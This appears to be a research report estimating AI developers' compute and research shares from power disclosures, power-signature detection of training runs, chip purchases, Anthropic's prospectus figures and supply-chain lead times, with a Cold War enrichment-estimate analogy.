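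The exact rise is less certain than the table makes it look. OpenAI's 0.2 GW could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, which alone could account for the improvement in 2024. Rounding cannot explain the larger improvement in 2025, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for that year runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, or 660,000 to 1.15 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI also estimated the number of chips from the disclosed power, using reasonable assumptions about OpenAI's hardware, so its figures are not an independent check on the conversion.

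SpaceX's disclosures about Colossus 2 offer a partial check. The first group of chips there comes to about 278,000 H100-equivalents on 239 MW of IT power, or 1.16 million per gigawatt. If cooling and losses add 20–40%, that falls to between 830,000 and 970,000 per gigawatt of total facility power, close to the OpenAI figure. An observer therefore has to know whether a company is reporting IT power or total facility power.

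Estimating power capacity from electricity consumption also requires knowing what percentage of that capacity is used on average. At the typical 60–80%, OpenAI's 1.9 GW would consume 10,000 to 13,300 GWh in a year.

### What the load could reveal

The pattern of electricity use could also give clues to what the chips are doing. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips each process their own part of the data, then exchange results and update the model before starting the next round together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how this affects the power supply, using readings from a real training run.

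A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, and its draw can drop almost to idle levels while it exchanges results. Since all the chips switch at about the same time, a data center's demand can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. Most of the variation in the run that Choukse and colleagues studied was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second.

Chips that serve customers also vary in their power use, but requests arrive at different times, so the variations largely cancel. If N chips each vary by the same amount, their combined variation grows in proportion to N when they are synchronised but only to the square root of N when they are independent. For example, 100,000 chips that each vary by 300 watts would produce a swing of 30 MW if synchronised but only about 0.1 MW if independent.

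Few people can see this pattern. Data center operators can read the power use of individual chips many times a second. Utilities commonly compare planned and actual use at intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If each round of training takes a second, a five-minute average blends about 300 of them, though it could still show when a site started or stopped a very large job. Some utilities have made faster measurements because power swings can damage generators and destabilise transmission lines, but measurements from whole data centers generally remain proprietary.

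In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter at the entrance to a data center could be used to distinguish training from inference. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. A single workload took 90% of the peak power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector used five minutes of readings to classify the main workload as training or inference.

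Looking for one fixed frequency works badly, because slow hardware and changes in temperature alter the length of each training round. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal. It divides the readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strong each frequency is in every frame, and looks for a strong signal that moves only gradually. The score is:

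V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, and k_j is the position of the tracked frequency in frame j. L measures how far that frequency stands out from the others in the same frame. The second sum subtracts a penalty for each jump in frequency, so random peaks at unrelated frequencies score poorly. The detector reports training if V is higher than in 99% of cases where inference is the main workload.

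With this threshold, the method detected at least 96% of the simulated training runs. A test for a fixed frequency found 98% when the average length of the rounds was stable, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The new method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only a third of the runs, so ordinary utility data would be useless for detecting them.

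The result shows that the method could work if real data centers behave like the simulation. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data. Regular batches of inference, such as a bulk evaluation of a model, could also resemble training. The researchers cite other work that used a probe on a chip's power cables to separate training from inference with 97% accuracy, but that requires much closer access.

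More public data on the power use of individual chips is becoming available. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) includes power readings from four H100s fine-tuning a model and one running inference. The dataset's regularity measure is low when a few frequencies account for most of the variation and high when many contribute equally. But experiments this small are a poor guide to a large data center. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training on a single chip changed its power use by only about 0.4%, because the large swings in power come from many chips waiting for one another.

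Even a very good detector would reveal only part of a developer's research. It would find large synchronised runs, but final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. Kimpson and colleagues treat small training jobs as background that the detector should ignore. It would also miss research agents, which run inference.

### Smoothing

Data centers are also starting to remove these swings to protect the grid. Nvidia says power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the load.

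Software can steady chips' power use by giving them extra calculations whenever it drops. One version slowed training by less than 5%, but the extra calculations waste energy if they do no useful work. Nvidia's GB200 can instead hold its power above a chosen minimum. In a simulation based on a real training run, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. Batteries or other storage in the racks can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they calculate, which avoids most of this waste but requires more equipment.

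Smoothing the load with extra calculations or a minimum power level increases energy consumption, so an observer would overestimate how much useful work the chips had done. On the GB200, power can still vary by at least 20% of the chip's rated power at the highest minimum setting, so some of the signal could survive. Enough storage could flatten the load almost completely. A meter between the storage and the chips would still record the swings, but an outsider would need the operator's cooperation, or a legal right, to install one. A flat load is therefore not evidence that a site has stopped training or that its operator has something to hide.

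### The Soviet enrichment estimate

During the Cold War, the CIA successfully used estimates of electricity supply to gauge activity at a secret site. In *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), Henry Lowenhaupt describes how his colleague Charles Reeves estimated the power supply to a Soviet uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals.

In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph of the region's electricity control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A wall board showed power stations, transmission lines and substations. The censor had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture. But Reeves had once controlled the Boston area's electricity supply from a similar room. He recognised one hydroelectric station because he had seen the layout of its connections in a Soviet trade journal, and worked outwards from there.

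Reeves's analysis took months of comparison with other evidence. Lowenhaupt lists 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. One Soviet book described a new 102-mile line from a northern power station "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured that distance on the map and found that it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk instead. Photographs from high-altitude balloons helped him trace other lines through the forest.

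In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and CIA analysts concluded from the images that his estimate was about 10% too high, which would put the true figure near 900 MW. This check also relied on photographs rather than meter readings, but they were much better evidence than the magazine had provided.

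The estimate was useful because a plant's output of enriched uranium was proportional to the power it consumed. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which repeatedly pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. The United States used the same process at Oak Ridge, so it could learn from its own plant how much electricity each unit of output required. An error of 10% in the power figure therefore meant an error of about 10% in the production estimate. The estimate would have been wrong if the Soviet Union had switched to a more efficient process, but software changes could not make gaseous diffusion more efficient every few months.

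AI research has no comparable ratio. To get from electricity to progress, an observer would have to multiply several quantities:

Research progress = energy × calculation per unit of energy × share used for research × progress per unit of research compute

An electricity meter measures only energy. Compute and effective training compute can both change while the reading stays the same, and effective training compute can grow through better algorithms alone. OpenAI's compute per gigawatt rose by about 43% in 2025. If the efficiency of training algorithms also tripled that year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their main calculation, a gigawatt would have provided 4.3 times as much effective training compute at the end of the year as at the start. With the tenfold improvement from another estimate they list, it would have provided 14 times as much.

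## Working out who uses the compute and for what

To estimate how much compute goes to research, an observer has to work out which developer uses a group of chips, and then how that developer divides them between research and customers. Contracts and disclosures help a good deal with the first step. For the second, outsiders relied mostly on press reports until October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing.

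### Compute by developer

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
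| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's memo, cloud bills, one large site |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Two closely studied sites in Memphis |

OpenAI's median is the highest, but its interval overlaps so much with DeepMind's that either could have been ahead.

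Epoch AI suggests checking the OpenAI figure against press reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At $2 an hour for an H100, a typical rental price, that would pay for about 913,000 H100-equivalents running all year. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 at the start of the year to 1,743,000 at the end, it averaged about 900,000. The close match is partly luck, because rental prices can easily be 25% lower or 50% higher.

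The evidence on Anthropic is harder to reconcile. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but its cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI thought Anthropic's spending might have risen steeply towards the end of the year, and later disclosures support this. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Subtracting its spending in the first three quarters leaves about $2.9 billion for the fourth.

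Anthropic's compute spending works out to about $1.10 an hour for each of its estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or somewhat more if the fleet was still growing. OpenAI seems to have paid nearly twice as much for each. Anthropic may get chips designed by Amazon and Google much more cheaply than OpenAI gets Nvidia's, or Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's fleet may be too high.

Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI labs use, so estimates of each lab's compute depend mainly on how the company divides its chips between the lab and other uses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including some it had probably not yet installed. It says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes compute that runs Gemini models for business customers, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's, and chips rented to other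 companies, which Epoch AI excludes. The other half includes DeepMind's research and recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind gets slightly under half of the total. Outside estimates for mid-2025 divided Meta's chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that select ads and posts. Meta then gave frontier AI a higher priority and began to rent extra capacity, so that split may no longer hold.

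The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's operating AI compute if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and 51% if they take two quarters. Most of the world's AI compute therefore probably went to other users. These included cloud customers, smaller language model developers and companies that run freely available models. Recommender systems, video generation, biology and robotics also need AI chips. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would raise those two developers' totals by roughly 25% each.

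A developer can grow by taking over capacity that would have gone to these other users. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years, and during that time they would grow a third faster each year than an observer would guess from worldwide chip sales. As they ran out of other users to displace, the gap would close and chip production would become a much better guide to their growth.

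### Anthropic's rental of Colossus

SpaceX paid for the two Colossus data centers in Memphis, but a competitor now uses many of the chips there. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2.

Applying the transfer of Colossus 1 alone to the estimates for the end of 2025 would cut SpaceXAI's compute by about half, to 315,000 H100-equivalents, and raise Anthropic's by a quarter, to 1,490,000. Anthropic would then have nearly five times as much compute as SpaceXAI, up from about twice as much, without anyone buying or moving a chip.

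*Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, which runs a market in private companies' shares, puts Anthropic's rent at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. The rent is a poor guide to the number of chips. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, it would cover about 860,000 of them, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 1. So Anthropic must have rented a large part of Colossus 2 as well or paid well above the usual rate. Epoch AI considers a large premium possible.

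The companies then signed further contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts their total value at up to $120.5 billion into 2029. Once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

Who uses the chips could also change again quickly, because either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If SpaceX did so and kept the chips for its own models, its research capacity could jump within months, again without a purchase.

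Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Part of Google's capital spending therefore pays for research at Anthropic, a competitor of DeepMind. A financing company may also own the equipment, as AI XPV Platform does with the TPUs it leases to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a similar $63 billion deal, announced on October 26, for equipment that Anthropic will lease from 2027.

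### Research and inference at four developers

The table gives the available estimates of how developers divided their compute before Anthropic's filing. The shares are calculated from the dollar amounts, except for OpenAI in 2025.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
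| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are the most reliable because they come from the companies' own listing documents. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. It took the research figure from a press report on training costs and calculated the cost of inference from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Together they total $6.8 billion, about 7% below the $7.3 billion that Anthropic later reported for all its compute in its draft prospectus.

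OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors in September of that year, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI started from $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Assuming three years would raise the research share only from 74% to 77%.

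Counting Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models would change the research share more. Microsoft runs the models in its own products, and OpenAI's inference bill probably excludes that cost. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's cost may be smaller than OpenAI's own. If the two were equal, research would fall to 58% of all compute used to run or develop OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's research share then fell by a third in 2025, to about half, while its research compute roughly tripled. Applying each year's share to the fleet at the end of that year gives about 290,000 H100-equivalents for research in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025. The share fell because the number of chips serving customers grew even faster. Z.ai's 95% share likewise isn't evidence of a large amount of research compute. The company earned only $27 million in the first half of 2025, so it had few customers to serve.

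Outsiders often try to estimate a developer's research compute from its final training runs, since they can sometimes work out the size of a run from the published model. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. For the two Chinese developers, they converted a run's size to dollars with the formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

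A training run of 10^25 operations on Nvidia H800 chips costs about $22 million at a price of $2 per chip per hour and 25% utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu consider utilization of 15–35% and prices of $1.50–3 plausible for most training, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and lasted 90 to 165 days. Using middle values of 65,000 chips and 120 days, at $2 per chip per hour, the cost comes to $374 million.

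MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu had expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not.

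An observer who knew the cost of a developer's final training runs could estimate the cost of its total research compute by multiplying by 4.4, using MiniMax's ratio, or by 10.4, using OpenAI's. The two estimates would differ by a factor of more than two.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, reported the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure, but not how it divides the compute. Tom's Hardware estimated the division from the company's cost categories. The last row is calculated from the dollar amounts.

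| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Research and internal share, at least | 51% | 66% |

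Anthropic's accounts have three main cost categories, and each includes some compute. Cost of revenue is mainly inference for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and experiments, and includes Anthropic's internal use of its Claude models. Sales and marketing includes partners' commissions. Tom's Hardware took total compute, subtracted the cost of revenue and its own upper estimate for free users, and attributed the rest to research and internal use. The result is a minimum, because both subtracted amounts may be too high.

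The residual includes more than research. If an Anthropic lawyer uses Claude to draft a contract, the compute could be in the same category as an experiment. Anthropic's internal inference is also in the same total as its training runs, so the categories don't allow the comparison that Chan and colleagues recommend between internal inference and inference for customers.

Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that the company built software to distribute work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Outsiders who identify the type of chips at a site therefore can't tell whether those chips are used for research, and can only apply the average share of compute that goes to research and internal use. If that share is 66%, Colossus 1 would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents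 for these purposes at Anthropic.

The shared pool also gives Anthropic some choice in how it assigns costs. If idle chips account for 5% of the bill, charging them to research instead of customers would raise the research share by five percentage points without changing what the chips do.

Cheaper serving also raised the research share. Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and 15 cents a year later. If serving paying and free users in 2026 had cost twice as much, the research share would have been just under 50% with the same research spending. A halving of serving costs could therefore explain the whole increase in the share.

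Anthropic's spending on compute for research and internal use rose 4.9-fold, while its whole compute bill rose 3.8-fold. If the research share had stayed at 51%, that spending would have reached about $4.6 billion instead of $5.9 billion. Most of the growth therefore came from the bigger bill, which outsiders could at least partly follow through Anthropic's suppliers. The larger research share raised research spending by about another 29%, which outsiders could not have seen from contracts or buildings.

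Anthropic also said that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. It could presumably have served more of them by giving research fewer chips, so the split suggests that it values research highly relative to immediate sales. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its competitors if it fails. This is a reasonable motive for a high research share, but a company that sells shares on the promise of better models would also want to emphasise its research.

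### Short-term capacity and long-term commitments

On November 2, Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $9.9 billion, up from $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Anthropic spent $5 billion of that on capacity rented under short-term commitments.

Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more when demand exceeds its capacity. Even at $4 an hour each, twice the usual price, $5 billion would rent about 570,000 H100-equivalents for a quarter, nearly half of Epoch AI's median estimate for the company's entire fleet nine months earlier. Anthropic could use these chips without waiting for a new data center because the suppliers had already installed them.

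Short-term capacity also makes spending a worse measure of compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic as saying that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, but the company gave no exact price difference. If short-term compute cost 50% more per unit, and all the second-quarter compute was at long-term prices, Anthropic's compute grew by about 47% between the two quarters, while its spending grew by 77%. If short-term compute cost twice as much, the growth was about 32%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the longer-term growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, but these figures also measure spending rather than compute.

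Higher prices for short-term compute can look like a shift towards research. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and about $1.72 in the third. Moving chips from customers to research would cause such a fall, but a 50% premium on short-term compute would explain all of it without any change in how Anthropic used its chips. The third-quarter figures do not include an updated share of compute used for research, which could settle the question.

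The company expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, but it has also signed very large contracts for later years. Totals published within five weeks of one another differ by more than $370 billion:

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, September 29 | Minimum spending over a decade, from a confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, October 26 | Agreements of $417 billion and reserved capacity of $125–150 billion |
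| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All the deals named in the prospectus, including maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | Purchase and lease commitments, including some signed after September |

The Reuters figure appears in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, and the Fortune figure in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The October filing left the total blank, so outsiders had to add up contracts with different terms. The rise in the table comes partly from new contracts and partly from broader definitions.

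The timing of the payments is a better guide to Anthropic's near-term compute than the total. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, $69.8 billion falls due within a year of the end of September. That is about 1.8 times the third quarter's annual rate, not counting any further rentals. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $105 billion a year, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

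None of these contracts commits Anthropic to a particular use of the chips. If customers bought less than expected, Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon the minimum payments, and it could use the spare chips for research at little extra cost. Large commitments can therefore lead to more research compute even if Anthropic signed them to serve customers.

Outside observers may find it somewhat easier to identify the compute Anthropic uses. The company is developing dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and data center operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. If Anthropic is the only user of whole sites, observers will have to guess less about who uses them, but they won't learn any more about how the company divides that capacity between research and customers.

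### Moving chips from customers to research

Anthropic switches some chips between training and inference every day. In *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, Albergotti reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was running Claude on a million Trainium2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier. According to Albergotti, most of the chips ran inference, but Anthropic used some for training in the evening and paused the training runs when customers returned in the morning. If a fifth of the chips trained models for eight hours a day, training would use 6.7% of total chip time.

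A permanent change could be much larger. Suppose a developer keeps its fleet fixed and raises the share for research from 50% to 70%. Research compute rises by 0.7/0.5 − 1, or 40%. The time in which ordinary growth would have produced the same increase is:

Months = 12 × ln(new share ÷ old share) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

If research compute would otherwise grow threefold a year, roughly the rate at which the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025, the developer gains the equivalent of 3.7 months of growth without buying any more chips.

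| Change in research share | Increase in research compute | Equivalent growth at threefold a year | Reduction in compute for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 20% | 2.0 months | 20% |
| 50% to 70% | 40% | 3.7 months | 40% |
| 50% to 90% | 80% | 6.4 months | 80% |
| 66% to 80% | 21% | 2.1 months | 41% |

For comparison, Anthropic's increase from 51% to 66% would be worth about 2.8 months by the same formula.

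If serving customers becomes more efficient, a developer can reduce the compute it uses for them without customers noticing the whole reduction. In September 2026 Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model had cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through both lower prices and better efficiency. If efficiency alone cut the compute used for paying customers by a quarter, it would free nearly 7% of Anthropic's fleet, based on the first-half split. That would be enough to raise research compute by about 10% while customers received the same service.

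Reallocation can increase research compute only until research uses 100% of the total. A developer that starts at 50% can at most double its research compute, which equals 7.6 months of growth at threefold a year. One that starts at 66% can increase it by only about 50%, which equals 4.5 months. Reallocation can give research a sudden boost, but it can't sustain an acceleration for years unless something else improves.

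Research effort would probably increase by less than compute. In the production function with equal weights and σ = 1, 40% more compute for experiments raises research effort by 18% if research labor stays the same. Using some of the extra chips to run research agents would also raise research labor, which could make the gain larger.

An increase of 40% is also small compared with the uncertainty in outside estimates. A figure 40% above Epoch AI's median for the whole fleet would still be inside the 90% interval for DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, though slightly above it for OpenAI and well above it for SpaceXAI. Estimates of research compute are less certain, because the observer has to multiply an uncertain fleet size by an uncertain share used for research.

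If the share of compute used for research changed while the fleet stayed the same size, more accurate estimates of the fleet would not reveal the change. An observer would need figures for the research share itself, measured the same way before and after. Anthropic's published index of research automation can't replace those figures, because it rates how much of the work Claude leads, not how many chips the work uses.

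## How quickly each indicator responds

A developer could respond to faster research within days, but most outside evidence of that response would appear months or years later. Lead times and reporting lags both contribute to this delay, and a shortage of chips, memory and power equipment lengthened many lead times in 2026.

### Delivery and construction times in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year predates the shortage. In November 2026, eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* cited supply chain sources who said new orders would take 26–40 weeks for B300 chips and 14–26 weeks for GB300s. Suppliers were still filling earlier orders on schedule, so an observer who tracked only deliveries would not yet have noticed the longer wait.

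Chip makers also have to secure memory well ahead. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that manufacturers had already finished much of their negotiation over the next year's capacity. By October, AI and cloud companies were signing agreements for three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (The Standard) reports that the memory maker Micron had agreements for most of its 2027 high-bandwidth memory. Micron expects its expansion to produce its first silicon wafers in mid-2027, but not to affect supply much until a few quarters later.

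Power equipment takes longer still. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025, cited by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, but that is a maximum and does not show that the average had risen.

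CNA's *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*, a Reuters analysis from November 2026, puts the average wait for a gas turbine in the United States at six years. Smaller turbines take 18–36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Some companies avoid the wait by buying used turbines or converted jet engines. In April, for example, the data center builder Crusoe ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, with a total capacity of 650 MW.

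Epoch AI found that the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years for whole data centers. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which probably took somewhat longer.

Installing the chips adds more delay. In Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, Huang said that equipment takes four to five months after it arrives to produce its first useful output. He was promoting a product meant to cut this to about one month, which gave him a reason to choose a high figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that hyperscalers got its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month. The largest buyers may be faster than the rest.

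### When the figures become public

Quarterly accounts combine recent events with much older ones. Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25, 2026, and the company published its results on November 17, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The public therefore waited about three weeks to learn of sales made on the last day of the quarter, and 16 weeks to learn of those made on the first. Alphabet published its results on October 28, four weeks after its quarter ended and 17 weeks after it began.

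Purchase commitments appear in the same accounts. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 25. Nvidia expects to fulfill about 30% of the total after January 2028. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, so the jump may reflect the memory shortage more than new plans for data centers.

Free satellite images of a construction site arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but sharp ones are sporadic. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after it gets a roof, and it moves the date back if cooling or power equipment is still missing. A site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time a new permit or image shows that it has passed 1 GW. Some companies call a site "operational" from the day it first draws power, others from the day its first group of chips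 comes online.

| Indicator | Lead time | Reporting lag | Source for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | 14–40 weeks to delivery | Companies rarely publish orders | eTeknix, November 2026 |
| Supplier revenue | As for chip orders | 3–16 weeks after the sale | Observer, November 2026 |
| Capex | As for chips or buildings | 4–17 weeks after the spending | Observer, November 2026 |
| Purchase commitments | Months to more than two years until delivery | 3–16 weeks after signing | Tom's Hardware, November 2026 |
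| Construction | 1–3.6 years to reach 1 GW | Days to months, depending on images and permits | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Grid connections | Up to four years for a large transformer alone | Developers keep most individual requests private | pv magazine, May 2026; KEDT, December 2026 |
| Power use | None once the chips run | Operators rarely publish readings | Choukse and colleagues, 2025 |

### A timeline from month 0

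Suppose a developer's research speeds up in month 0, and its managers take until month 3 to approve large contracts. The table uses the delivery times and reporting lags above.

| Month | What the developer could do | When an outsider could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move chips from customers to research | Perhaps never; tighter usage limits could appear within days |
| 1 | Rent short-term capacity | Within weeks if rental prices rise; months 2–5 from accounts |
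| 3 | Sign contracts for chips and cloud capacity | At once if it announces them; otherwise months 4–7 |
| 3 | Start clearing land for a data center | Within days or weeks if someone is watching the site |
| 6–12 | Receive the chips it ordered in month 3 | Months 7–16, from the supplier's revenue |
| 7–17 | Start running those chips | No regular publication |
| 15–46 | Reach 1 GW at the new site | Weeks to months later, from images and permits |

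A shortage makes renting harder. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found in March that cloud companies had sold out of on-demand chips and that customers had booked all capacity due to open before August or September. Smaller amounts were still available in October. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* describes 128 eight-chip servers in China, about 1,000 chips in total, that a renter could have within about 20 days. Anthropic's third-quarter spending shows that a developer with enough money could still rent on a much larger scale. One with less money would have to rely on reallocation, which is the hardest to detect from outside.

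Suppose a software-led acceleration began on July 1, 2026 and lasted nine months, which Forethought considers possible. On its usual schedule, Alphabet would publish two sets of quarterly accounts before the acceleration ended, covering July to December. By then outsiders might also have seen rising rents, new contracts, cleared land and the first deliveries of extra chips. Any data center begun in response would still be under construction, and the accounts would not separate spending prompted by faster research from the growth already under way.

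The delay would be longest for a developer that wanted a very large increase in compute. Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase, though it considers four months plausible too. It also notes that a builder can save time by applying for permits before securing the money.

### Purchases as forecasts

The same timeline limits what an observer can infer from capacity opening now. On Epoch AI's range of build times, a site that reached 1 GW in November 2026 would have started construction between about April 2023 and November 2025. Its managers decided to build it based on what they expected at the time. If research sped up in the summer of 2026, the site may have contributed to the speedup, but it can't have been built in response to it.

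Companies can order power equipment long before they have a contract to supply the electricity. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to power Microsoft with them. The order was evidence that Chevron expected demand for the electricity, but it was not evidence about Microsoft's research.

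An AI developer's own orders are better evidence, because its managers know its unpublished results. If they expect agents to take over much of the research next year, they may order chips before any acceleration happens. But they would also place large orders if they expected more customers or feared a shortage. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies rushing to buy hardware before prices rise further, which tightens supply and raises prices again. A developer that buys well ahead, as Anthropic does, also has to base its orders on sales forecasts.

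Small orders are ambiguous too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. He has signaled that he would rather lose customers for a while than overbuy. A developer with that policy could expect much faster research and still order cautiously, because faster research doesn't guarantee income in time to pay the bills.

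### Rental prices for chips

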